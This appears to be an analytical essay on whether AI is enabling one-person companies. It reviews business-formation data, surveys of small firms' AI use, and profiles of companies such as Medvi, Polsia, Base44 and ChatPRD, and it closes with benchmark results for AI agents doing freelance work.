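Small firms accounted for the entire increase, rising by nearly eight per hexagon while large ones fell by about three. "Small" here means registered capital below one million yuan, about $140,000. Registered capital is the amount shareholders commit to put in, so it is a poor measure of staff numbers. More direct measures changed far less, with the average number of shareholders falling by 1.4% and the number of executives by 0.8%. Founders who had started another firm in the previous three years made up a slightly smaller share, which suggests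 more beginners were entering.

Two other events could have produced much of this pattern. China abandoned its zero-Covid restrictions in December 2022, about a week after ChatGPT came out. Retail had the largest increase in new firms, and catering and entertainment rose too, as they would in a reopening. ChatGPT was never officially available in mainland China, and domestic chatbots arrived over the following year and a half, so AI use is unlikely to explain any increase in the first few months. The second event was a revised Company Law, passed in December 2023 and in force from July 2024, which gave shareholders five years to pay in the capital they had registered. This discouraged people from registering large amounts they never intended to pay.

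Comparing hexagons within a city removes such national changes only if they add the same number of firms to each hexagon. Suppose small-firm registrations rise by 40% everywhere in a city. A business district that used to get 50 a quarter gets 20 more, and a suburb that used to get five gets two more. If the business district had an AI patent and the suburb did not, the method would attribute the difference of 18 firms to AI expertise.

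Cai and colleagues looked for this problem by examining hexagons with more business activity than their AI patents would predict. The effect on small firms there was about 85% smaller than in the main analysis. But that test leaves out the business activity that goes along with AI patents, which is the part that could be misleading. Comparing percentage growth between equally busy districts would be more convincing. Without that comparison, the study provides good evidence that China's new firms became smaller on paper, but only weak evidence that AI was the reason.

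### One-person sellers above a million dollars

None of these studies shows how many one-person firms have high revenue. Asia Business Daily's *Why Hire Employees?* (2026), which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report of July 2026, gives figures from Stripe. Thousands of one-person businesses on Stripe's platform had annual revenue above $1 million. Their number doubled between 2023 and 2025, and the number above $10 million tripled.

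Tedeschi and colleagues write that Stripe cannot tell one-person firms from employers when they sign up, so the count of one-person firms must depend on later information or an estimate. The count could easily still include a seller who has since hired two people, or one who pays ten contractors. The Census Bureau's count of nonemployers could also include firms that pay contractors.

Stripe's growth also affects the count. If it had 40% more one-person customers in 2025 than in 2023, and the same share of them passed $1 million, the number above $1 million would rise by 40% without any founder doing better. *The SaaSpocalypse was more like a RenaiSaaS* (Tedeschi, 2026) describes a Stripe index that follows the same businesses over time to avoid distortion from the company's market share and changing mix of customers. The count of million-dollar sellers is not an index of this kind. Tedeschi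 and colleagues say that the share of solo businesses reaching meaningful income levels has risen along with the number, which is better evidence than the count alone.

Sellers can also take money through banks, app stores or other payment companies, so some million-dollar firms will look smaller in Stripe's data than they are. Tedeschi (2026), in *Introducing the Stripe AI Index*, gives this as a reason payment data cannot replace audited accounts.

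Revenue of $1 million may also leave little profit. 凤凰网科技 reports that one founder in the Journal's article was losing money on many customers because of what he paid for AI. These sellers are also rare. If there were 9,000 and all were American, they would make up about 0.03% of the country's nonemployers.

Stripe's *Solo founding is at an all-time high* covers startups incorporated through Atlas, the company's service for setting up businesses. Among those with a single founder, median revenue in the first six months was 23% lower in 2025 than a year earlier, while revenue at the top tenth was 19% higher. The top tenth made 61 times as much as the median, up from 34 times four years before.

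The median can fall even if AI makes every founder more productive. Easier tools may bring in people who would not otherwise have started a company, and the median would fall if many of them had a weak idea or little time. A falling median does mean that the million-dollar sellers are a poor guide to what a typical newcomer can expect.

In such figures, "solo founder" means only that there is no cofounder. According to Carta's *Solo Founders Report 2025*, which covers companies that manage their shares through Carta's software, the share of new startups with one founder rose from 23.7% in 2019 to 36.3% in the first half of 2025. But these founders hired their first employee sooner than founding teams did. Some may be replacing a cofounder with an employee, and their companies soon stop being one-person firms.

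### A comparison that would isolate AI

Business formation had other reasons to grow after 2019. In 2020 the US government offered small firms pandemic loans that required little more than a tax number, which encouraged people to apply for one. Those loans ended in 2021, so they can't explain the rise since late 2024, as Tedeschi and colleagues point out. But delivery apps, online marketplaces and a shortage of office jobs could have contributed. Stripe found that applications generally grew faster in industries that use more AI. But applications in transport and warehousing, where many people drive for a living, grew far more than the sector's AI use would predict, according to DoNews.

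Researchers could better estimate AI's effect by linking existing records of business applications to later tax returns, which show revenue, costs, wages and payments to contractors. They could then compare the growth of one-person firms with that of small employers, both in occupations where AI helps a lot and in those where it helps little. Suppose that one-person firms grew by 40% and small employers by 5% in the first group of occupations, against 25% and 5% in the second. One-person firms would have outgrown small employers by 35 points in the first group and 20 in the second, leaving a difference of 15 points that AI might explain. Subtracting one gap from the other removes the effect of anything that favours solo work equally in every occupation, such as a tax change. A wave of laid-off programmers turning freelance would still look like an effect of AI.

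Only random assignment can deal with that. A government or a foundation could hold a lottery among people who have asked for advice on starting a business, give the winners a year of free access to the best AI agents, and follow everyone through tax records. If 12% of the winners and 10% of the others started a firm, the trial would need nearly 4,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Since anyone can already use a free chatbot, the trial would measure the effect of the best agents beyond that of free chatbots. It could also show whether the winners' firms made a profit and whether they paid contractors for work that employees would have done.

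## What small firms report in surveys

Researchers have to survey owners of new firms to learn whether they use AI, because counts of new firms do not show this. The biggest American survey that asks about AI use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which samples 1.2 million businesses and sends questions to a sixth of them every two weeks.

### AI use by firm size

In early October 2026, 24.6% of American businesses told the Census Bureau that they had used AI in the previous two weeks, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. In *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, Willison (2026) averaged the six latest surveys for each size of firm.

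| Employees | Share using AI |
|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 23.3% |
| 5 to 9 | 21.1% |
| 10 to 19 | 22.1% |
| 20 to 49 | 23.8% |
| 50 to 99 | 27.9% |
| 100 to 249 | 33.5% |
| 250 or more | 40.7% |

Together, the six surveys cover the whole sample once. They go back to July, when fewer firms used AI, which is probably why most rows are below the overall figure.

Large firms use AI much more than small ones, but below about 50 employees size makes little difference, and the smallest firms do not have the lowest rate of use. They seem to have caught up recently. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) found no significant change in AI use between December and May among firms with fewer than 20 employees, and put the rate for those with four or fewer below 20%. A small firm's industry probably predicts its AI use better than its size does. In May, nearly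 40% of businesses in the information sector used AI, compared with about 14% in retail.

The survey covers only businesses with employees, so it leaves out most one-person companies. A founder with one assistant falls in the first row of the table.

### Why the wording changes the answer

Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that use by that measure rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in late 2025. The Bureau then began asking about use in "any of its business functions", and the figure jumped to about 18%. A roofer who used ChatGPT only to write quotes could truthfully have answered no to the old question and yes to the new one.

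The wording changed again on 19 October 2026. Following an executive order, the survey now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", and explains that this used to be called artificial intelligence. Some owners may think the new term doesn't cover the chatbot they use, but the question also gives more familiar examples, such as marketing and customer service, which could remind others of something they do use. The first results with this wording were due on 5 November, so any sudden change from then on may be due to the wording rather than to what firms are doing.

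Payment records don't depend on how survey questions are worded, but they miss the use of free chatbots and include unused subscriptions. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that more than half of businesses were paying for an AI product by September 2026, about twice the Census rate. The data appear to come from customers of Ramp, which provides company payment cards, and these firms may be more interested in new software than the average small firm. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses the accounts of small firms that bank with Chase, which are probably more typical.

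How a survey finds its respondents can matter even more. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Of these firms, 61% used at least one AI application. Inc. Arabia reports that official statistics for 2025 put the share at 17% for small firms and 30% for medium-sized ones. The OECD reached its respondents through online platforms, where digitally minded owners are easier to find, and it describes the sample as unrepresentative.

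### What owners say has changed

An earlier OECD survey is more reliable because its sample was representative. *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* (2025) reports on interviews in late 2024 with more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in Austria, Canada, Germany, Ireland, Japan, Korea and the United Kingdom. Interviewers spoke to the person in each firm who knew most about its technology, often the owner. They found that 31% of the firms used generative AI, ranging from 24% in Japan to 39% in Germany. A firm counted as a user even if only one person there used it.

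One-person companies in the survey were half as likely to use generative AI as the largest firms, according to the OECD. Firms used it more for peripheral work than for core activities, and more for simple, one-off tasks than for complex, recurring ones. The most common use was in marketing and sales.

| Reported effect | Share of firms using generative AI |
|---|---|
| Better employee performance | 65% |
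| Helped the firm to scale up | 35% |
| Less work for staff, or for a solo owner | about a third |
| More revenue | 26% |
| Less reliance on outside contractors | 14% |
| No effect on the number of staff needed | 83% |
| Fewer staff needed | 9% |
| More staff needed | 6% |

Far more firms reported better performance than higher revenue. AI may be speeding up tasks that were not limiting sales. Owners may also find it easier to notice a better email than to work out why sales rose.

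More firms had cut back on contractors than needed fewer staff, so a freelance designer or translator may have lost work without any employer's headcount changing. This matters for claims about one-person companies because a solo founder has no staff to cut, which makes contractors the obvious place to save.

Among users that had experienced a skills gap, 39% told the OECD that generative AI had helped make up for it. Yet 20% of users thought AI had increased their need for highly skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, while only 9% thought it had reduced that need. These results are compatible because a shop owner can use AI to draft a contract without a lawyer, but then need someone skilled to check it.

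The most common reason for not using generative AI, given by 57% of non-users, was that it did not suit the firm's work. Half also mentioned a lack of skills among employees. These answers date from late 2024, before most small firms could have tried an AI agent, so some owners who saw no use for AI then might well see one now. The seven countries surveyed are all rich, so the Kenyan trial of an AI adviser, which found no average gain, is a better guide for owners in poorer countries.

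### Nine in ten executives saw no effect

Central banks have asked executives more direct questions. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) draws on surveys of nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, conducted between November 2025 and January 2026. The Atlanta Fed, the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank ran three of the four surveys. They do not pay respondents, and the American and British teams recruit by telephone to confirm who is answering, which keeps out the impostors common in paid online surveys.

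Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, but 89% of executives reported that it had not affected productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment. The average reported productivity gain was 0.29%. If the 11% of firms that reported a productivity effect all used AI, then another 58% used it and reported none.

The question makes small or indirect gains easy to miss. It asked how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee", according to slides from the Bank of England. An owner who uses AI to finish the accounts on Friday instead of Sunday, but sells the same amount as before, should answer that AI had no effect. Executives also chose from five broad categories, and someone who thought AI had added half a percent may have ticked "no impact". Many firms were hardly using AI, and the executives themselves used it for about an hour and a half a week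 on average.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, in *AI, productivity, and work*, got a more positive answer with a different format, asking 734 American finance executives to estimate in percentages how much AI had changed their firm's revenue, employment and productivity. The answers on revenue and employment implied a productivity gain of roughly 0.6% for 2025, as would follow if AI raised revenue by 1% and employment by 0.4%. Executives gave higher figures when they estimated productivity directly.

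Baslandze and colleagues think the extra productivity is probably real but either hasn't shown up in revenue yet or takes the form of better quality, which sales figures don't capture. The executives could also be overestimating it, like the programmers in METR's 2025 trial who felt faster but worked more slowly. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because even the lower figure depends on executives' guesses about how AI affected their revenue.

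Workers are more positive than either group of executives. In a European Central Bank survey in June 2026, about 56% of those who used AI at work thought they had completed more work with it, according to EconoTimes' *Euro Area AI Users Report Completing More Work as Reviews Limit Gains*. Workers whose output had not increased most often attributed this to the extra time needed to review what the AI produced. Review time also limited the gains of engineering teams that adopted coding agents.

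### Small firms expect to hire and large ones to cut

Firm size affects what executives expect from AI more than what they have seen so far. In the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, large firms expected AI to reduce their workforce, while smaller ones often expected it to add a few jobs. Yotzov and colleagues also found that larger firms in Britain expected bigger productivity gains and bigger job losses. The smaller firms in these surveys are not always small. The British panel has no firms with fewer than ten employees, according to an earlier version of the paper by Davis, Foster and colleagues (2026). The German panel accepts firms with a single employee.

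The Census Bureau has better data on how AI has already affected small firms. Between November 2025 and February 2026, it asked businesses how AI had affected their total employment over six months. Tabarrok reports that 95.7% of firms said employment had not changed, 2.3% said it had risen and 2.0% said it had fallen, with similar answers from firms of every size. These percentages probably refer only to firms that use AI, because when the Bureau first asked, two years earlier, 5.4% reported a change although only about 5% of all firms were using AI.

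The Census percentages also give a five-person firm the same weight as a firm with 5,000 workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms were using AI that winter and that those firms employed 32% of workers. A few large employers could therefore cut many jobs without noticeably changing the share of firms that report a cut.

The executives in the four-country survey expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. Their past predictions of their own sales and headcount a year ahead have been fairly accurate. American firms have also predicted their own use of AI well. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% planned to be using it within six months, and roughly that share were by the end of June, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). But accurate sales forecasts are only weak evidence that executives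 can forecast AI's effect.

### Losses before gains in American factories

An effect of zero could also come before a larger one. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested this by linking Census surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021 to data on how the factories performed, rather than asking managers to guess what AI had done for them.

Factories that adopted AI became less productive and less profitable in the short run. They also accumulated more half-finished goods, invested in robots and shed workers, as one would expect of a factory reorganizing its production. Those that had adopted earlier grew faster in later years. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because performance dips before it climbs. But the later growth applies only to factories that survived, so it overstates how well adopters did as a whole.

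The losses were concentrated among older businesses. At older factories, about a third of the loss came from abandoning structured management practices, such as tracking output against targets. A young firm has fewer routines to disrupt, so it may get through the dip more easily. That would fit the startup records, in which young firms changed their staffing more than old ones after ChatGPT came out.

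I would not lean on this heavily for founders, because the study covers industrial AI from before ChatGPT.

A factory has to fit a defect-detection system to its machines, whereas a founder can subscribe to a chatbot one month and cancel it the next. The J-curve, in which productivity dips after a technology is adopted and rises later, is also a convenient excuse, since any technology that has not raised productivity could still be in the dip.

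### Why surveys and trials can disagree

An owner answering a survey has no control group. Suppose a café's sales rise by 10% in the year after its owner starts using AI for promotions. If sales at similar cafés without AI rose by 8%, AI can account for only about two percentage points of the increase, but the owner sees only the 10% rise. In a bad year, sales might fall by 3% when they would have fallen by 6% without AI, and the owner would wrongly conclude that AI did nothing.

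Surveys and trials may also measure different benefits. Owners who use AI to finish work earlier would rightly report a lighter workload, but the main results of the trials on founders' earnings don't include workload. Owners who spend the saved hours on other work, such as redesigning a menu, may feel more productive even though neither their workload nor their income changes.

Comparing AI users with non-users in a survey doesn't isolate AI's effect, because the two groups already differ in other ways. Yotzov and colleagues found that British firms using AI tended to be larger, more productive and better paying, with younger directors. Firms whose productivity grew faster in 2025 were also more likely to use AI. AI may have caused some of that growth, but well-run firms would probably have grown faster anyway and tried AI sooner.

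Firms that say they use AI may use it very differently. A florist who asked a chatbot for a Mother's Day slogan gives the same answer as an online shop where AI handles every refund. Among smaller firms in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues, 65% of AI spending went on subscriptions, services and training, so the florist may be closer to the typical case. If nine users in ten gain nothing and the tenth gains 10%, the average gain is 1%, and 90% of users truthfully report no effect. The executives' answers are therefore compatible with large gains at a small number of firms, and are weak evidence of what a founder could achieve by reorganizing the whole business around AI.

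### Surveys from companies with something to sell

Software companies publish many of the most quoted figures on small firms and AI. According to Capsule, which also sells software to small businesses, Salesforce's sample leans towards growing companies, and the marketing software firm Thryv surveys its own audience. Growing firms have more money for new tools, so a survey that contains too many of them will show a correlation between AI use and growth even if neither causes the other.

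A survey of a vendor's own customers also leaves out the firms that cancelled. If 100 firms buy an AI tool, 40 cancel because it doesn't help, and 54 of the remaining 60 are satisfied, the vendor can truthfully report that 90% of its customers are happy, although only 54% of the buyers were. The vendor also chooses the questions and which answers to publish.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce is a business lobby, so it has interests too. Its *Empowering Small Business* (2026) says that AI use "is leading to small business job growth". But in the Census Bureau's much larger survey, almost as many firms said AI had reduced their employment as said it had increased it.

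## One-person and very small companies with large reported revenue

Even if nine in ten executives see no effect from AI, a few small firms may have gained enormously from it. Journalists have profiled several, the largest with annual sales of $401 million. To assess each case, readers need to know how much of the revenue was profit, who worked for the company without being on its payroll, and who checked the figures.

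### Medvi's two employees and many suppliers

Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, is the company that Altman thought had won his bet. Matthew Gallagher opened it in September 2024 after working on it for two months and spending $20,000, according to The Star's *How AI helped 1 man (and his brother) build a US$1.8 billion* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times profile. In 2025 it had sales of $401 million and a net profit of $65 million, or 16.2% of sales. The Times saw Medvi's financial records, so these figures are better checked than most.

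Gallagher said in April that Medvi was taking in more than $3 million a day, or about $1.1 billion a year. The projection of $1.8 billion for 2026 therefore relied on a lot of further growth, some of it from erectile dysfunction drugs that Medvi started selling in February.

Gallagher used AI to write the software and the website, make the advertisements and answer customers. The chatbot sometimes invented prices, which he honoured. When customers asked for a human, it sent them to his mobile phone, and he took more than 1,000 calls. He then handed the calls to OpenLoop Health and CareValidate, two companies that sell the parts of an online clinic as a package. They also handled the doctors, pharmacies, shipping and legal compliance. As Medvi grew, Gallagher replaced his AI accounting tools with an accounting firm, and an online legal service with a law firm. He also took on two contract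 engineers and several media agencies, but the only employee he hired was his brother.

Hims & Hers, an older competitor of Medvi, has 2,442 employees and revenue of $2.4 billion, or about one employee for every million dollars. At that ratio, Medvi would have needed about 400 employees for its 2025 sales. AI did some of the work those employees would have done, but people at other companies did much of it, and Medvi paid for their work out of the $336 million it spent on platform fees, marketing and software.

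Gallagher's previous startup sold wristwatches, employed 60 people and never made a profit. This time he had a product in huge demand and suppliers offering a ready-made business, so AI may not explain the difference. Keeler (2026), in *The MEDVi Files*, describes a marketing guide, filed in court, in which OpenLoop offers page layouts, prescriptions, pharmacy services and payment handling to anyone who wants to start a telehealth brand. A lawsuit against OpenLoop lists about a dozen other brands that used it. A founder who used little AI could probably have run such a business with very few employees too.

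Outside marketers also found many of the customers. One of them, The Offer, charged Medvi for each customer it brought in and said in court filings that it generated "tens of millions of dollars" in revenue for Medvi each month. Even $20 million would have been more than half of Medvi's average monthly sales in 2025, which were about $33 million. The Offer was suing over about $1.06 million in unpaid invoices, so it had a reason to stress its importance. Gallagher estimated that "maybe 30%" of advertising went through such marketers (Buntz, 2026, *The New York Times spotlighted MEDVi*).

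### How Medvi won its customers

The main criticism of Medvi concerns its advertising. In *Sleaze at Scale*, an article for the technology site Futurism, Dupré traced one before-and-after picture of a supposed patient to a Reddit user who had lost weight in the mid-2010s after giving up alcohol. Someone had changed his face in the picture. A doctor whom Medvi's website presented as a partner told Futurism he had nothing to do with the company. Gallagher acknowledged to the Times that the first website had used altered photos.

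In early April 2026, Buntz found more than 5,000 active ads for Medvi on Meta's platforms, many in the names of apparently invented doctors. Gallagher blamed outside marketers and said Medvi works to take such ads down. In February, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had sent Medvi a letter warning that its marketing falsely implied the FDA had approved or evaluated its drugs. Medvi replied that the website in question belonged to a marketing agency and that Medvi had never received the letter, although it was addressed to Medvi.

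AInauten's *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article* (2026) reports that the Times later added an editor's note acknowledging that its profile should have said more about Medvi's practices. AI makes it cheap to produce fake patients and doctors as well as honest advertisements. Medvi's sales figures cannot show how many customers came because of the fakes.

Medvi's profits may also be hard to sustain. It sells compounded drugs, which pharmacies mix themselves. US law generally bars pharmacies from copying approved drugs except in cases such as shortages. By February 2025, the FDA had declared an end to the shortages of the two main weight-loss injections. Many sellers have since added ingredients such as vitamin B12 to make their versions different, but the FDA said in April 2026 that these versions may still count as copies.

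Medvi also faces a lawsuit in California over spam email, which seeks $1,000 per message on behalf of at least 100,000 people. A full award would come to at least $100 million, more than the $70 million to $80 million in profit Medvi had earned by April. These are allegations, and Medvi may win or settle for much less.

### Polsia and the businesses it runs

Ben Broca, who also goes by Ben Cera, is the founder and only employee of Polsia, which sells an AI "co-founder" to people with a business idea. In *The one-person unicorn* (Garfinkle, 2026), Broca says the software builds a product from the customer's idea, fixes bugs, answers support requests and runs advertising. It works overnight and emails the owner a report.

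Broca runs Polsia in much the same way. AI handles his email, helps write and debug the code, answers customers and processes refunds, according to 凤凰网科技. He told Garfinkle that he also relies on a law firm and an infrastructure team at another company. Polsia therefore fits the definition of a one-person company, although more than one person works on it.

Most of the published revenue figures are run rates, which project a recent period's revenue over a full year. A company that takes in $833,000 in a month has a run rate of $10 million, even if half its customers leave the month after. Broca reported a run rate of $4.5 million in March 2026. By late May it was $10 million, according to Mixergy's *Polsia* (2026), a podcast interview in which the interviewer put online sceptics' challenges to him. In July he had 10,000 paying customers and expected about $10 million in revenue for the year.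 If all these figures are right, growth slowed sharply after May, though the annual forecast may also have been cautious. The run rate had more than doubled in about two months, and growth at that pace would have taken the year's revenue far beyond $10 million. Even a constant $10 million run rate would have brought in about $5.8 million from June to December.

Broca has not reported a profit. 凤凰网科技 identifies him as the founder who lost money on many customers because of AI costs. He was using Anthropic's Claude to handle their requests, and Anthropic charges by use. At that rate of loss, a thousand customers who each paid $50 a month and used $70 worth of Claude would lose him $20,000 a month. Broca has since switched to free open models from China, though the computing power to run them still costs money. He says he has saved millions of dollars in wages by not having a team of software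 engineers.

The revenue figures come from Broca or his software. *How a Solo Founder Cloned Himself With AI*, a profile by henrythe9th, is based mostly on details from Broca's own AI agent, which declined to help work out the company's revenue. Investors have since put in $30 million at a valuation of $250 million, according to GTMnow's *Inside the Company that Raised $30M at a $250M Valuation*. They presumably looked at the accounts first, but the valuation was 25 times the run rate, so it mostly reflects expected growth.

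No figures have surfaced for what the customers' businesses earn, but Polsia's prices allow a rough estimate. andrew.ooo's *Polsia*, a blog post from early in the company's growth, gives a price of $50 a month plus 20% of the customer's revenue. At that price, 10,000 subscriptions would bring in $6 million a year. If the other $4 million of a $10 million run rate came entirely from the 20% share, the customers' businesses would have combined sales of $20 million, or an average of $2,000 a year each. Each customer would pay Polsia $1,000 of that, $600 for the subscription and $400 as its revenue share.

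The true average could be lower, since some of the $4 million may come from more expensive plans or other charges. A few successful businesses could also account for most of it. Either way, the typical customer is probably earning very little, and customers who earn nothing will eventually stop paying $50 a month. Polsia's revenue therefore depends on whether its software can run a business profitably.

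### Base44's headcount when Wix bought it

The sale of Base44 is better evidence of what a very small team can build, because the buyer paid cash. Base44 lets people create apps by describing them in ordinary language. Maor Shlomo, an Israeli programmer, founded it and was its sole shareholder. The website company Wix bought Base44 in June 2025, when Base44 was six months old, for $80 million, with further payments if it met revenue targets by 2029.

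Calcalist, an Israeli business newspaper, called Base44 a "one-man startup" but said in the same article that it had fewer than ten employees. Globes' *Wix acquires Israeli vibe coding co Base44* reported six employees, all hired the month before. Bort's *Six-month-old, solo-owned vibe coder Base44 sells to Wix for $80M cash* reported that Wix confirmed a total of eight.

If Globes is right about the hiring dates, Shlomo ran Base44 without employees for most of the time before he sold it to Wix. That would make it a strong example of one person building a popular product quickly, since it had 250,000 users within six months. But he had started hiring before the sale, and $25 million of the price went to employee retention bonuses, so Wix evidently wanted the team as well as the product.

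According to Shlomo, Base44 made a profit of $189,000 in May 2025. At that rate it would make about $2.3 million a year, so Wix paid roughly 35 times its annual profit. The purchase seems to have worked out well for Wix. Sacra, which researches private companies, estimates that Base44's annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions) rose from a few million dollars at the time of the sale to $59 million at the end of 2025 and $200 million in August 2026. That growth came after Base44 joined a large company, so it doesn't show what a solo founder could have achieved.

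### Two smaller firms that report a profit

Claire Vo started ChatPRD in late 2023 while she was an executive at a technology company. ChatPRD helps product managers write specifications and plan projects. She built the first version by pasting in code from ChatGPT, charged $1 a month for it, and worked alone for nine months before hiring an engineer. She expects a profit of at least $1 million in 2026, according to 凤凰网科技.

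ChatPRD has more than 100,000 users and uses nine AI agents, including one that answers sales enquiries and another that manages Vo's calendar. Vo says she is the company's only full-time human employee, according to International Business Times' *The Next Million-Dollar Company Could Have Just One Employee* (2026). The engineer may have left or may work part-time. Vo thinks people give AI too much credit and underrate her effort, and she regards her industry contacts and reputation, which a beginner would lack, as decisive.

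Troy Johnston's business in Orlando is much smaller. He used AI to write an app that helps people get the most out of their credit card benefits. The business has no employees and makes a profit of about $3,000 a month, which was still growing in July 2026. Johnston worries that anyone else could build the app just as easily. Nobody outside either company appears to have checked these figures, though Johnston's is modest enough that there is little reason to doubt it.

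### Founders who earned almost nothing

Failed one-person companies get much less coverage. *跟风“一人公司*, a June 2026 article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, gives five people's own accounts of trying to build a one-person company with AI.

A 31-year-old software architect in Chengdu left a large technology firm in January. He was working nine or ten hours a day, six days a week, and had launched two products that nobody used and earned nothing. AI could make a simple web page in a minute, a job that would have taken him a day, but he still had to write most of the complicated code himself. His AI subscription cost about $20 a month, whereas hiring someone for marketing would have cost about $1,000.

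A product manager in Hangzhou could build a website demo in two hours instead of a month. He quickly made four products without thinking about how to sell them, and none found users. His business had brought in just over 2,000 yuan (about $280) in total, compared with his previous salary of 30,000 yuan a month. A programmer in Shenzhen found customers, but went back to a job after one cancelled a large project and another withheld the final payment.

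The fifth, a former corporate trainer, was earning about 20,000 yuan a month and had come across 50 to 60 AI-based one-person companies. He judged that about 20% of them (ten to twelve) supported their owners and that fewer than 10% (at most five) paid as well as a job. These figures are one man's impression of people he happened to meet, and many of the projects were probably only months old, so some may do better later. He also thought that the few successful founders would have succeeded without AI.

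The architect suspected that many published success stories were inflated. He thought some founders exaggerated their revenue, others had spent more on marketing than they earned, and a third group had large teams but claimed to work alone so they could sell courses.

In another American case, Samir Ahmad left the telecoms company Verizon after nearly 20 years and used AI to write a business plan and market a coaching firm, but the business faded within months. He now works for a utility.

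### Why ten success stories prove so little

Suppose 100,000 people start one-person companies with AI, and ten of them each earn $10 million in revenue. If everyone else earns nothing, average revenue is $1,000 and the median is zero. If the other 99,990 each earn $60,000 instead, magazines can still run the same ten profiles. A reader could not tell from the profiles which case was real.

Success stories can also become more common without the odds improving, because more people are trying. If 20,000 people had tried before AI, with the same one-in-10,000 chance, about two would have succeeded spectacularly. If AI persuaded five times as many people to try, about ten would succeed at the same odds. The number of people trying seems to be growing fast. An accelerator in San Francisco for solo technology founders had 4,500 applicants for ten places in its latest round, almost five times as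 many as when it began in May 2025, according to 凤凰网科技.

Some people also earned a lot on their own before generative AI. Going by DoNews figures, about two million American solo operators had sales above $100,000 in the early 2010s. Stripe's count of one-person sellers above $1 million implies that at least a thousand or so were earning that much in 2023, after ChatGPT's release but before coding agents could build and maintain a product.

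### Whether a one-person billion-dollar company exists

As of early December 2026, no one-person company is publicly known to have reached a $1 billion valuation, the test that Fortune and The Economist apply. The table shows how far the profiled companies are from that threshold.

| Company | Owner and employees | Largest reported figure | Who has checked the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medvi | 2 | $1.8 billion in sales, projected for 2026 | The New York Times saw accounts showing $401 million for 2025 |
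| Polsia | 1 | $250 million valuation | Presumably its investors |
| Base44, at its sale | 7 or 9 | $80 million sale price, plus later payments | Wix, as the buyer |
| ChatPRD | 1 full-time | At least $1 million in profit, expected for 2026 | Nobody outside the company, as far as is known |
| Johnston's app | 1 | About $36,000 in profit a year | Nobody outside the company, as far as is known |

Polsia is a one-person company, but its valuation is a quarter of the $1 billion benchmark. It may be the company Amodei meant in May when he said that one person had a business worth several hundred million dollars.

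Medvi had two people and no official valuation when the Times profiled it. A price of $1 billion would have been about 15 times its 2025 profit, and some buyers might pay that for such a fast-growing company. The lawsuits and the uncertain legal status of its main product would deter others. Forrester's *Beware The Magical Two-Person, $1 Billion AI-Driven Startup* also argues that the story looks less promising on closer inspection.

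A looser definition would accept a billion dollars in annual sales and a second employee. Medvi may meet it this year, since sales of $3 million a day would be enough, but there are no full-year figures yet. Medvi does not qualify if the two people and their AI tools must also do most of the work, because it depends on doctors, pharmacists, call staff and marketers at other firms.

A private company could also have passed the mark without telling anyone. Amodei's forecast still has a few weeks to run.

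## Tests of AI agents on paid work and in charge of shops

Medvi's founder used AI for much of his work but still paid engineers, accountants, lawyers and a call service. A company without such people would need AI agents to finish paid work to a professional standard and to run the business from day to day. Researchers have tested the first ability by giving agents real freelance projects. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI, has tested the second by putting agents in charge of simulated and real vending machines, a shop and a café.

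### Freelance projects judged against a professional's work

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an AI agent can complete a whole freelance job. The researchers bought finished work from professionals, mostly through the freelance platform Upwork. The 240 projects include product design, architecture, video, game development and data analysis. Each comes with a written brief, any files the job requires, and the professional's finished work. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the longest took more than 100 hours.

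An agent gets the brief and files and produces a version of the work. Three trained evaluators compare it with the professional's version and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as the work ordered. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. Those six were worth $1,720 of a total of about $144,000, so they were cheaper than average. The evaluators found poor quality in 46% of the agents' work, missing parts in 36% and corrupted files in 18%. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The agents did best at editing audio, designing logos, writing reports and programming simple charts.

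In its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published thirteen months later, Anthropic reported rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The best agent now completed almost a hundred of the projects, up from six.

A founder who hires freelancers for this kind of work could save a lot. If a founder has ten jobs that would cost $200 each, and an agent tries them all first and succeeds at four, the founder pays freelancers $1,200 instead of $2,000. The founder would also have to pay the AI's fees and spend time checking its work. The evaluators took about 11 minutes to judge each project, and they could compare it with a professional's version, which a founder would not have.

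In a fully AI-staffed company, an agent would have to pick out the four good results. Mazeika and colleagues traced many of the failures in 2025 to agents that could not check their own work and fix the mistakes. The automation rate is based only on the finished product, so it does not measure whether Fable 5.2 can identify its bad projects.

The index also leaves out much of a founder's daily work. It has no projects that require talking to the client or working in a team, and none whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking.

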